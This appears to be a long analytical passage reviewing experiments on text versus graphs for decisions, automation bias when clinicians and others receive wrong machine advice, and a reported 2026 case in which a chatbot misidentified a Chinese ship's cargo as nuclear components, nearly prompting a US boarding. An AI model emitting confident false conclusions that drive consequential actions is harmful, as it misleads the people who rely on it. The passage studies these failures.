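Everyone in the experiments with confidence bars and colored words read text. Few experiments have given some people text and others a graph or dashboard of the same data. In one early experiment, doctors and nurses chose better actions from an expert's written summary than from the graphs they used every day. In another, people who got weather forecasts in words did better in a game than people who got charts. More recent experiments with chatbots have found little or no improvement in decisions.

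### Monitor graphs in neonatal intensive care

Sensors on a newborn in intensive care record heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and a monitor draws each one as a line. The lines contain artifacts, which are changes caused by the equipment rather than the baby. For example, when a probe falls off, its line drops rapidly to zero.

In 2005 Law and colleagues tested whether written descriptions would help staff more than graphs. They showed 40 doctors and nurses data recorded from former patients, half as graphs and half as text, and asked them to choose from 18 possible actions. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text, and took no longer.

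Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the 2005 experiment and added computer-generated text. Their 35 participants worked in the neonatal unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, and 12 had taken part in the earlier experiment. Each person saw 24 new scenarios, eight in each format. Each scenario covered about 45 minutes of data, and participants had three minutes to respond to it.

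A consultant and two experienced nurses wrote the expert texts. Each described the data separately, and then they agreed on one version. They avoided clinical interpretation but left out artifacts and mentioned only obvious changes, such as a sustained rise in heart rate.

The score for a scenario rewarded appropriate actions and penalized harmful ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{appropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all appropriate actions}} - \frac{\text{inappropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all inappropriate actions}}$$

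Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones scored 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The highest possible score was 1.

| Staff | Graphs | Expert text | Computer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Staff did best with the expert text and about equally well with the graphs and the computer text. The differences between staff groups could be due to chance. The evidence for the expert text is moderate. When van der Meulen and colleagues compared all three formats in one test, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). An analysis by scenario gave a much clearer result, but its reported statistics imply far more cases than the 24 scenarios, so it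 probably overstates the evidence.

The scoring may also have favored the expert text. The three clinicians who wrote it had decided in advance which actions were appropriate. A writer who thinks a baby needs suction is more likely to notice and mention the changes that point to it, even without interpreting them. A computer scientist checked the texts for clinical interpretation, but this wouldn't remove bias in the writers' choice of facts.

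The program had no such information about the answers, and the staff did no better with its text than with the graphs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting an expert choose what to show than for replacing graphs with text. In the program's favor, the staff did as well with its summaries as with graphs, even though they used graphs every day and had no practice with the summaries.

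### How BabyTalk turned signals into sentences

The program, BT-45, was a prototype from the BabyTalk research project. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* explains that BT-45 combined signal processing, medical reasoning and language generation. It first searched the signals for artifacts, patterns and trends. It then inferred relationships between events, such as a change in the baby's oxygen level and a change in the equipment settings. Finally, it selected what to report and put it into sentences, using an organized vocabulary of neonatal concepts. Its developers specified this process themselves, so BT-45 was not a language model.

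Staff called some of BT-45's summaries "awkward" or "inconsistent", without knowing that a computer had written them. The experts' texts were longer, had a more connected narrative and more often grouped related measurements. This comparison used an old program, and current language models can write much more smoothly, but a smoother summary would still help only if it contained the right facts.

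The experiment doesn't show whether text can convey uncertainty, because the writers' task didn't include conveying it and nobody asked the staff how sure they were. According to Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser's *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (2016), systems like BT-45 generally treated their data as precise and correct.

Removing artifacts from a summary also hides the judgment that they were artifacts, which could be wrong. On a graph, a nurse can see a line fall to zero and check whether the probe is loose. If a writer or a program mistakes a real collapse for a loose probe and leaves it out, a nurse who reads only the summary has no reason to check. Missing the collapse this way is the same kind of omission error as trusting an empty drone display.

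### A weather game with known probabilities

Gkatzia and colleagues studied uncertainty directly. In an online game, 442 adults used weather forecasts to choose between two places to send an ice-cream seller, and rated their confidence in each choice. The forecasts gave the probabilities of different temperatures and amounts of rain, and the program drew the actual weather at random from those probabilities. Players who were confident in a choice won more if it was right and lost money if it was wrong.

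Some players saw only graphics, some saw only text, and some saw both. The researchers took the graphics from an earlier version of the game and had chosen them because people understood them best.

| Forecast | Average winnings | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics only | 81 | 78.5% |
| Text only | 101 | 66% |
| Graphics and text | 118 | 83.7% |

Players with text alone won about 25% more than players with graphics alone, and players with both won about 45% more. The evidence is stronger for the combination, because the researchers report that players with both formats won significantly more than those with graphics alone (p = 0.03) but give no such test for text alone across all players.

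The benefit of text also came mainly from women, who won 61 on average with graphics and 114 with text. Men did about equally well with every format, averaging roughly 97 with graphics and 91 with text, assuming women made up the same share of each group. Players were recruited through social media, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the difference, so the finding should be replicated before anyone designs separate forecasts for men and women.

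The way the text was written is one possible explanation. In one version, the program looked up each probability in a table based on World Meteorological Organization guidelines. A 30% chance of rain became "Sunny intervals with rain being possible - less likely than not". Such a table avoids the errors that many language models make when putting probabilities into words. Adding "less likely than not" also limits how differently people can interpret "possible".

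However, these rules may not be why the text helped. A second version imitated television forecasters and turned the same forecast into "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which doesn't mention rain, and players did not do significantly worse with it. Perhaps both versions helped by making it obvious which place would be drier. If the chance of rain is 30% in one town and 60% in the other, a player only needs to know which is lower to choose a town, though the size of the chance still matters when deciding how confident to be. Someone who would cancel an outdoor wedding at a 20% risk of rain needs the number, and "mainly dry" would mislead them.

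The experiment therefore shows that people can make good decisions from text about uncertain data, at least when the text is based on correct probabilities, but not that putting the uncertainty into words caused the improvement.

### A loan adviser on a dashboard and in a chat

Readers of the neonatal summaries and the weather forecasts couldn't ask questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether a conversation helps people decide when to follow an AI's advice. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, a set of methods for showing why a model made a prediction.)

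In one experiment, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person first decided alone, using 11 facts such as income and credit history, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. Another could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as a chart of the most important facts or the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got these explanations from a chatbot with fixed menus, which for one group also steered people back to the facts they had relied on at first. The last group typed questions to an agent based on the language model GPT-4, which chose an explanation and elaborated on it in its own words.

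| Interface | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong first choice | Kept a right first choice when the AI was wrong | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 89% | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Menu chatbot with steering | 85% | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 89% | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

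Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but none made them significantly more accurate, and no group matched the AI's 70% accuracy. Much of the over-reliance did not depend on conversation, since the share of right answers that people kept fell from 57% to 29% with the dashboard alone. The menu chatbots were not clearly different from the dashboard.

The GPT-4 agent was worse than the dashboard on this measure, and He and colleagues conclude that it amplified over-reliance. But people in both groups switched to the AI's answer equally often, in 57% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. If the 11% is accurate, the agent made people worse at knowing when to switch.

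That figure may be unreliable, because the measures don't fit together as simple rates. People who saw only the prediction switched in 31% of their disagreements. Yet the table implies that they switched in 35% of cases when the AI was right and 43% when it was wrong, and an overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts. The published figures are averages over people, not decisions, which could explain part of the mismatch. People who never had a right answer to give up may also have been counted as zero. There may have been many of them, since the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications. A group that tended to agree with the AI from the start would then get a low score without abandoning any right answers.

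The comparison also tested more than language, because the agent added its own explanations to the charts and its users read different content from the dashboard group. Agent users also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks, and tired people may accept advice more readily. The researchers had planned the other comparisons in advance but added the agent as a follow-up. The result justifies a larger test, but it isn't yet strong evidence that fluent language causes over-reliance.

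The paper's abstract says that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the AI. The one objective measure compared the three facts that people considered most important for their own decisions with the AI's ranking, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse on it than the other groups with explanations. This measure tested whether people shared the AI's reasons as well as whether they knew them. Someone could understand that the AI relied on credit history and still think that income mattered more.

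Higher trust doesn't explain the agent's effect either. People with the dashboard or a menu chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the prediction, but trust did not differ clearly between chatbot and dashboard, and the GPT-4 group's trust was, if anything, slightly lower. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which an explanation makes people think they understand a system better than they do. People who felt they understood the AI better tended to over-rely on it more, which fits this idea, but the experiment didn't vary the illusion.

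### Comparisons from 2026

A small experiment from May 2026 tested the value of conversation separately from that of the explanations. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave all 42 participants the same dashboard for a model that predicted bike rentals. Half could also question a language-model assistant, while the others had a page of fixed questions and answers. The researchers had deliberately trained the rental model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

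Participants practiced with feedback and then made predictions without help. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. People who had used the assistant had an average error of 101, and people who had used the fixed page had an average error of 98. The assistant group also did no better at explaining how the model worked (50% correct against 47%) or at finding where it went wrong (34% against 31%).

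Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this result much, but 42 people are too few to be sure. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 13 rentals either way, so the assistant could have done anything from lowering the average error by 10 rentals to raising it by 15. Both groups also read text, so the comparison tests the benefit of asking questions, not of language.

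These participants beat their model, while people in the loan experiment did worse than theirs. The difference may come from practice. The bike participants knew in advance that the model was flawed and saw its errors on 16 examples before the test. Half of these were cases the model got badly wrong, which made its weaknesses unusually easy to learn. An operator who sees one false drone alert a month would learn much more slowly.

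*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) has the cleanest design but the fewest participants. Five people with healthcare backgrounds each used a dashboard and a chat assistant, which gave access to the same predictions and explanations from a model that predicts heart disease. When a user typed a question, the language model only chose which calculation to run. Ordinary code ran it and displayed the result in a fixed template, and the language model never received the result.

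With a chatbot, people usually ask questions in ordinary language and get answers in a language model's words. This design changed only how they asked. The language model could still select the wrong calculation, but the interface listed the calculations it had run, so users had a chance to notice. In a sensor system, the same method would let an operator ask about an alert in ordinary language and still see the exact radar and camera scores.

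Participants found the assistant easier to start with and liked that its answers covered one patient at a time. They also liked that the dashboard showed information about the whole model and the individual patient together. All three participants who gave interviews recommended combining the two interfaces. Five participants are too few to show which interface leads to better decisions.

The largest of these 2026 experiments, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), assigned each of 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard for three factory tasks of increasing difficulty. The chatbot reduced mental effort overall and made people faster at the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface consistently made people more accurate. People's skill with data did not reliably change the results.

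A likely reason is that a chatbot gives its answers one after another. This works for looking up a single machine's output, but someone comparing output, faults and delivery dates across several machines must remember earlier answers or scroll back, while a dashboard shows all the values at once. An operator with one drone alert might therefore do well with a chatbot, but an operator with 12 alerts from different sensors would probably need a display as well.

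### What people prefer and what helps them

People are poor judges of which format serves them best. In the 2005 neonatal experiment, most of the staff said they preferred the graphs, although they had chosen better actions with the text. In the weather game, players with text alone felt much less confident than players with graphics alone, yet they won more on average. If the hospital or the weather service had chosen a format by asking its users, it would probably have kept the graphs.

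*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) found that people often preferred a chatbot because it was useful and efficient. When they were asked which interface they would use if they had to be confident, their preferences shifted towards the dashboard, which many considered closer to data they could inspect. In the larger factory experiment, people also did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions. Asking users only whether they like a chatbot would miss these reservations, and asking about their confidence would still not show whether their decisions were right.

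This finding about readers does not depend on who or what wrote the text, so it still applies to interfaces with language models. The finding that people made better decisions with text applies less readily. In the neonatal unit, experts had selected the facts, and in the weather game, a program had worked from correct probabilities. If a language model drops a reading or overstates a probability, its text lacks these safeguards, even if it is well written.

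Showing the text and the data together is the most promising arrangement so far. Players in the weather game who saw both won the most, though not significantly more than those who saw only text. But a second format protects people only if they use it to check the first. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, adding the source passages to ChatGPT's explanation did not clearly help readers when the explanation was wrong. A useful test would be to show drone-display operators an occasional false sentence, such as "Radar and camera both indicate a drone", beside a correct camera score of almost zero, and count how many notice before they send out a patrol.

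## Clinicians and other operators given wrong machine advice

Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to false machine output since at least the 1990s, long before people could discuss that output with a chatbot. In most of these experiments, the advice was a printed diagnosis, a category or a mark on an image. The results show how much harm wrong advice does by itself, which is the baseline for measuring any extra effect of fluent text.

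### How many errors wrong advice adds

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, mostly from healthcare and aviation, to examine what happens when decision support is wrong. In most of the studies, people performed better overall with decision support than without it.

Four healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. In three of them, participants read electrocardiograms (ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect written interpretation from a computer. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Goddard's doctoral thesis reports that people with the faulty computer output made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it.

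Wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26% (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), an absolute increase of 12 percentage points. Of every 54 errors people made with the wrong output, about 42 would probably have happened without it. An experiment that counts only how often people agree with wrong advice will therefore overstate automation bias.

Goddard prefers to count "negative consultations", in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Advice also helped in these studies. In one from 1999, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In another from 2005, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

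The 2005 figures imply that 28% of cases went from wrong to right. The clinicians therefore corrected about two fifths of their wrong answers and abandoned about a quarter of their right ones. They gained overall because they started with so many wrong answers. A clinician who was right 90% of the time and changed answers at the same rates would gain 4 percentage points and lose 22. Experts probably change their answers less readily, but the calculation shows why a system that helps beginners can harm specialists.

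### Radiologists and wrong mammogram categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how much experience protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine a patient's next steps, and saw a rating supposedly suggested by an AI for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

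| Radiologists | Correct rating with a correct suggestion | Correct rating with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got over half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than the other two groups.

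The radiologists did not always follow the suggestion, and gave a different rating in about a fifth of the cases where it was correct. The fall of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong advice, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the experiment therefore compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Part of the fall is the loss of help that a correct suggestion would have given.

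### Cancers that the software left unmarked

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot experiment from July 2026 in which ten readers examined 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

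The readers seem to have dismissed many false marks but trusted the absence of a mark, which leads to omission errors. The false marks may have been easy to reject because software tends to raise false alarms where a person would see nothing suspicious, an explanation Goddard's thesis cites from an older study.

The tool gave each region a score from 0 to 100 and marked only regions that scored at least 10. On one normal mammogram, it marked two regions with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that image without the tool, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. But a cancer with a score of 9 would have looked the same as healthy tissue with a score of 0, because the display showed the tool's confidence only for regions it marked.

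Automation bias could explain these results, but so could the readers becoming more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second round. That would also have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy cases. Eye tracking gives some support for automation bias, because the readers looked less intently at the missed cancers when they had the tool, but the difference was small (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47).

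Less experienced readers don't always dismiss an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions.

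### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured airplane belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, randomly assigned to be correct or incorrect, and could change their answer.

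Participants changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted participants in about half the rounds, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. This was fairly reasonable, because the task was very hard. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

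Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge about AI with an index that combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of programming or using it. The estimated rate of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

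The figure for the top of the index is uncertain because it comes from a fitted curve and few participants were near that end. About three quarters scored below 0.31, the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions completely correctly. A lower rate of change isn't always better, because the measure counts changes to right answers as well as to wrong ones.

Horowitz and Kahn also looked at how participants who had done poorly in practice changed their answers after AI advice. The share of changes that went in the right direction rose from about 50% among people with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowledge about AI may therefore help people choose which advice to follow, as well as affecting how much they follow.

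Some participants read that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still in testing. The stronger description raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. Even if people had taken more notice of it, they couldn't have used a general description to identify which recommendations were wrong, because that requires a separate score for each case.

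### A confidence score beside each recommendation

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such a confidence score. Their 72 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about the person, including age and occupation, and the share of people with each characteristic who earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. They gave their own answer first and then decided whether to use the AI's instead.

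Half of the participants saw a sentence that gave the AI's confidence as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers were accurate. They chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so the AI was often unsure.

Showing the AI's confidence score improved trust calibration. Without the score, participants chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they chose the answer much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when confidence was below 60%. The score had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing that answer.

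But the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants working alone were right 65% of the time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people and the AI had trouble with the same cases. When the AI's confidence was low, participants were even less accurate than it was, so rejecting its answer didn't help. When its confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already.

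Participants would have done best on average by accepting every AI answer, and no confidence score can improve on that rule if the AI is more accurate than the person at every level of confidence. A score helps only when the person has better information in some of the cases where the AI's confidence is low. A drone operator who can check a low-confidence alert through binoculars could benefit from the score, but one who sees only the image the detector analyzed probably could not.

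The researchers tried to give some participants such an advantage by hiding a person's marital status from the AI. But hiding it lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83% in general testing, so participants gained little. In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how each fact had influenced the AI. The chart had no detectable effect on trust calibration, though nine people are too few to rule one out.

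Machine output can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents sometimes kept their rating of a mammogram but changed their confidence in it after seeing the AI's output. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When they changed the rating, they gave this reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had missed.

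### Physicians given wrong advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of wrong advice in a language model's prose. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

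Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The trial separately recorded whether the participating physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct.

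| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, its average score on the flawed cases was about 62%, or 23 points lower. The intervals may be too narrow because they are about as wide as they would be if all 264 answers were independent, but 44 people gave six answers each.

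The result shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so its result, like that of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice.

An earlier randomized trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), made that missing comparison between physicians who had a language model and the usual reference sources and physicians who had only the usual sources. Access to the model did not improve accuracy, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. If the same was true in Pakistan, the physicians with unchanged advice gained little from ChatGPT, and most of the 14-point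 difference was harm from the wrong advice. But the trial took place in late 2023 with different physicians, so this is only a rough guide.

### A risk percentage from a language model

Showing a number beside the text doesn't protect readers if the number is wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to judge 15 invented breast-imaging cases from written findings rather than images. Each case came with a percentage risk of cancer and a statement interpreting it. Each resident saw some estimates that agreed with expert opinion and others that contradicted it.

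| Residents | Correct next step with a right estimate | Correct next step with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The largest drop was on cancers. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 92% of these cases when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong, though each figure comes from only 25 answers. Even with a right estimate, they put just 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group, so they may have relied on the AI's advice to choose the next step even when that advice was right.

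Early-stage residents partly recognized the bad estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 4 when the estimate was right and 3 when it was wrong. Advanced residents' median confidence fell from 5 to 1. The early-stage residents' doubts were apparently too weak to change many of their decisions.

The percentage gave the likelihood of cancer but not the uncertainty of that estimate. A range might have helped, but there was no imaging model output from which to calculate one. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the cases and the percentages, and two radiologists had corrected them where necessary. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about smaller errors, which would be harder to notice.

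The advanced residents did much better than the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, despite having far fewer years of practice. This doesn't mean that a percentage and a sentence are safer than a bare category, because the tasks differed. The residents read findings that someone had already put into words, while the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The residents' answers also counted as correct if they fell within a broad group of categories.

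### What fluent text adds

None of these experiments shows whether people follow wrong advice more often because it is fluent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. Both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues could consult ChatGPT's prose, so the difference between them comes from the errors, not the style. Both versions of the breast-imaging cases also had the same format.

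Comparing results across experiments can't settle the question either. Accuracy fell by 60 points among inexperienced radiologists who saw only a category, and by 14 among physicians who were offered ChatGPT's advice. But the first figure covers only cases with wrong advice, while half the cases behind the second had correct advice. The physicians could also ignore ChatGPT and consult other sources, and they could earn marks for good reasoning even when their diagnosis was wrong. The older studies also involved language, since a computer's ECG interpretation is a short piece of text.

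Other experiments have tested parts of the problem separately. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers to medical questions when some of the answers included a first-person hedge, so wording alone can affect whether people accept a wrong answer. The neonatal experiments compared text with graphs, but none of the text was deliberately wrong.

A direct test would give one group of physicians a diagnostic model's label and confidence score, a second group a language model's account of the same output, and a third group no advice. The test should use the diagnostic model's real errors rather than planted ones, because a model's confidence score is often lower when it is wrong, and planting an error can remove that warning.

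Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt list several measures that may reduce automation bias and make wrong advice easier to resist, including training, making users accountable, changing where the advice appears on the screen and updating the confidence shown with it. They also suggest giving information rather than a recommendation. A language layer could do this by writing "The tool scored this region 35 out of 100" instead of "Biopsy recommended".

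Training may work better if it shows users the system's mistakes. Goddard's thesis cites a 2008 experiment in which people who had seen rare failures of an automated system during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues instead began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Users of a very accurate system will often see only correct advice at first too, so their training should include examples of its errors.

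## A false intelligence report written with a chatbot, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst used a chatbot to produce an intelligence report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Acting on the report, US forces prepared to board the ship. Nobody had planted this error, unlike most of those in the experiments on wrong advice, where researchers knew the right answers. CNN broke the story on September 18, 2026, relying on four anonymous sources. They explained how the error spread, but not how sure the chatbot or the report sounded.

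### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the report circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest retelling of the steps that CNN's sources described:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, which is its list of cargo.
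2. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered this intelligence into a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
4. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
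5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

Some steps have more sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, in which all four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two described the boarding party. One of those two and one other described the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

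Some retellings have already changed these details. *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) attributes the detail about the aircraft to "two others", which raises the number of people from three to four. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) attributes "entirely false" to more than one CNN source. A summary line for The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentified cargo to the analyst, while the article attributes it to the chatbot. All these articles rely on CNN, so they count as one report, like the copied reports in the experiment by Shao and colleagues.

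US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The public therefore has no official confirmation or denial of the four sources' account.

### What the account leaves out

CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

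The most important gap concerns confidence. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer or the analyst's report, so at least three explanations fit the account.

The chatbot may have stated its conclusion without expressing any doubt, and the report may have repeated it. If so, nobody left out a caveat when passing the conclusion on.

The chatbot may instead have written something like "possibly nuclear-related", and the qualifier may have disappeared when the analyst used AI to format the report. This is plausible because most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested were more likely to raise a sentence's certainty than to lower it when rewriting.

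Or the report may have expressed doubt, and commanders may have prepared the operation anyway. That could have been reasonable, because getting a team ready is much less risky than boarding a Chinese ship. A commander might start preparations at a probability of 20% and demand near certainty before boarding.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the chatbot stated the error without a hedge, a better model or a check of its answer would address the problem. If the chatbot hedged but the hedge was lost in the report, a fixed template could preserve it. If readers ignored the doubt, clearer rules for acting on weak evidence would help.

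It is also unclear why officials looked more closely. They may always examine the underlying intelligence before a boarding, in which case a safeguard worked, though very late, or the military may have been lucky that one officer became suspicious. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. The sources gave no rate, and one incident can't show how often such reports are wrong.

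The chatbot both interpreted the cargo information and wrote the answer, whereas in the drone example the result came from a separate system, the radar. The public account of the chatbot case mentions no probability from a separate system. The manifest may also have been ambiguous. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, which is why analysts disagreed about the aluminum tubes in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

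### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Intelligence agencies had trouble expressing doubt long before they had chatbots. Sherman Kent, a historian who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, described one case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

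Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a probability of about 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed assigning numerical ranges to such words. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 percentage points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. He called colleagues who resisted the idea "poets" and those who wanted numbers "mathematicians".

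The same essay also distinguishes information from judgment. An officer briefing colleagues on a photo reconnaissance mission who points to a map and reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway is stating something close to a fact. If the officer adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, that is a judgment. To take an invented example for the Chinese ship, "the manifest lists high-strength steel tubes" would be information, and "the tubes are for a nuclear weapons program" would be a judgment. A chatbot's answer can mix the two in one sentence.

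### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

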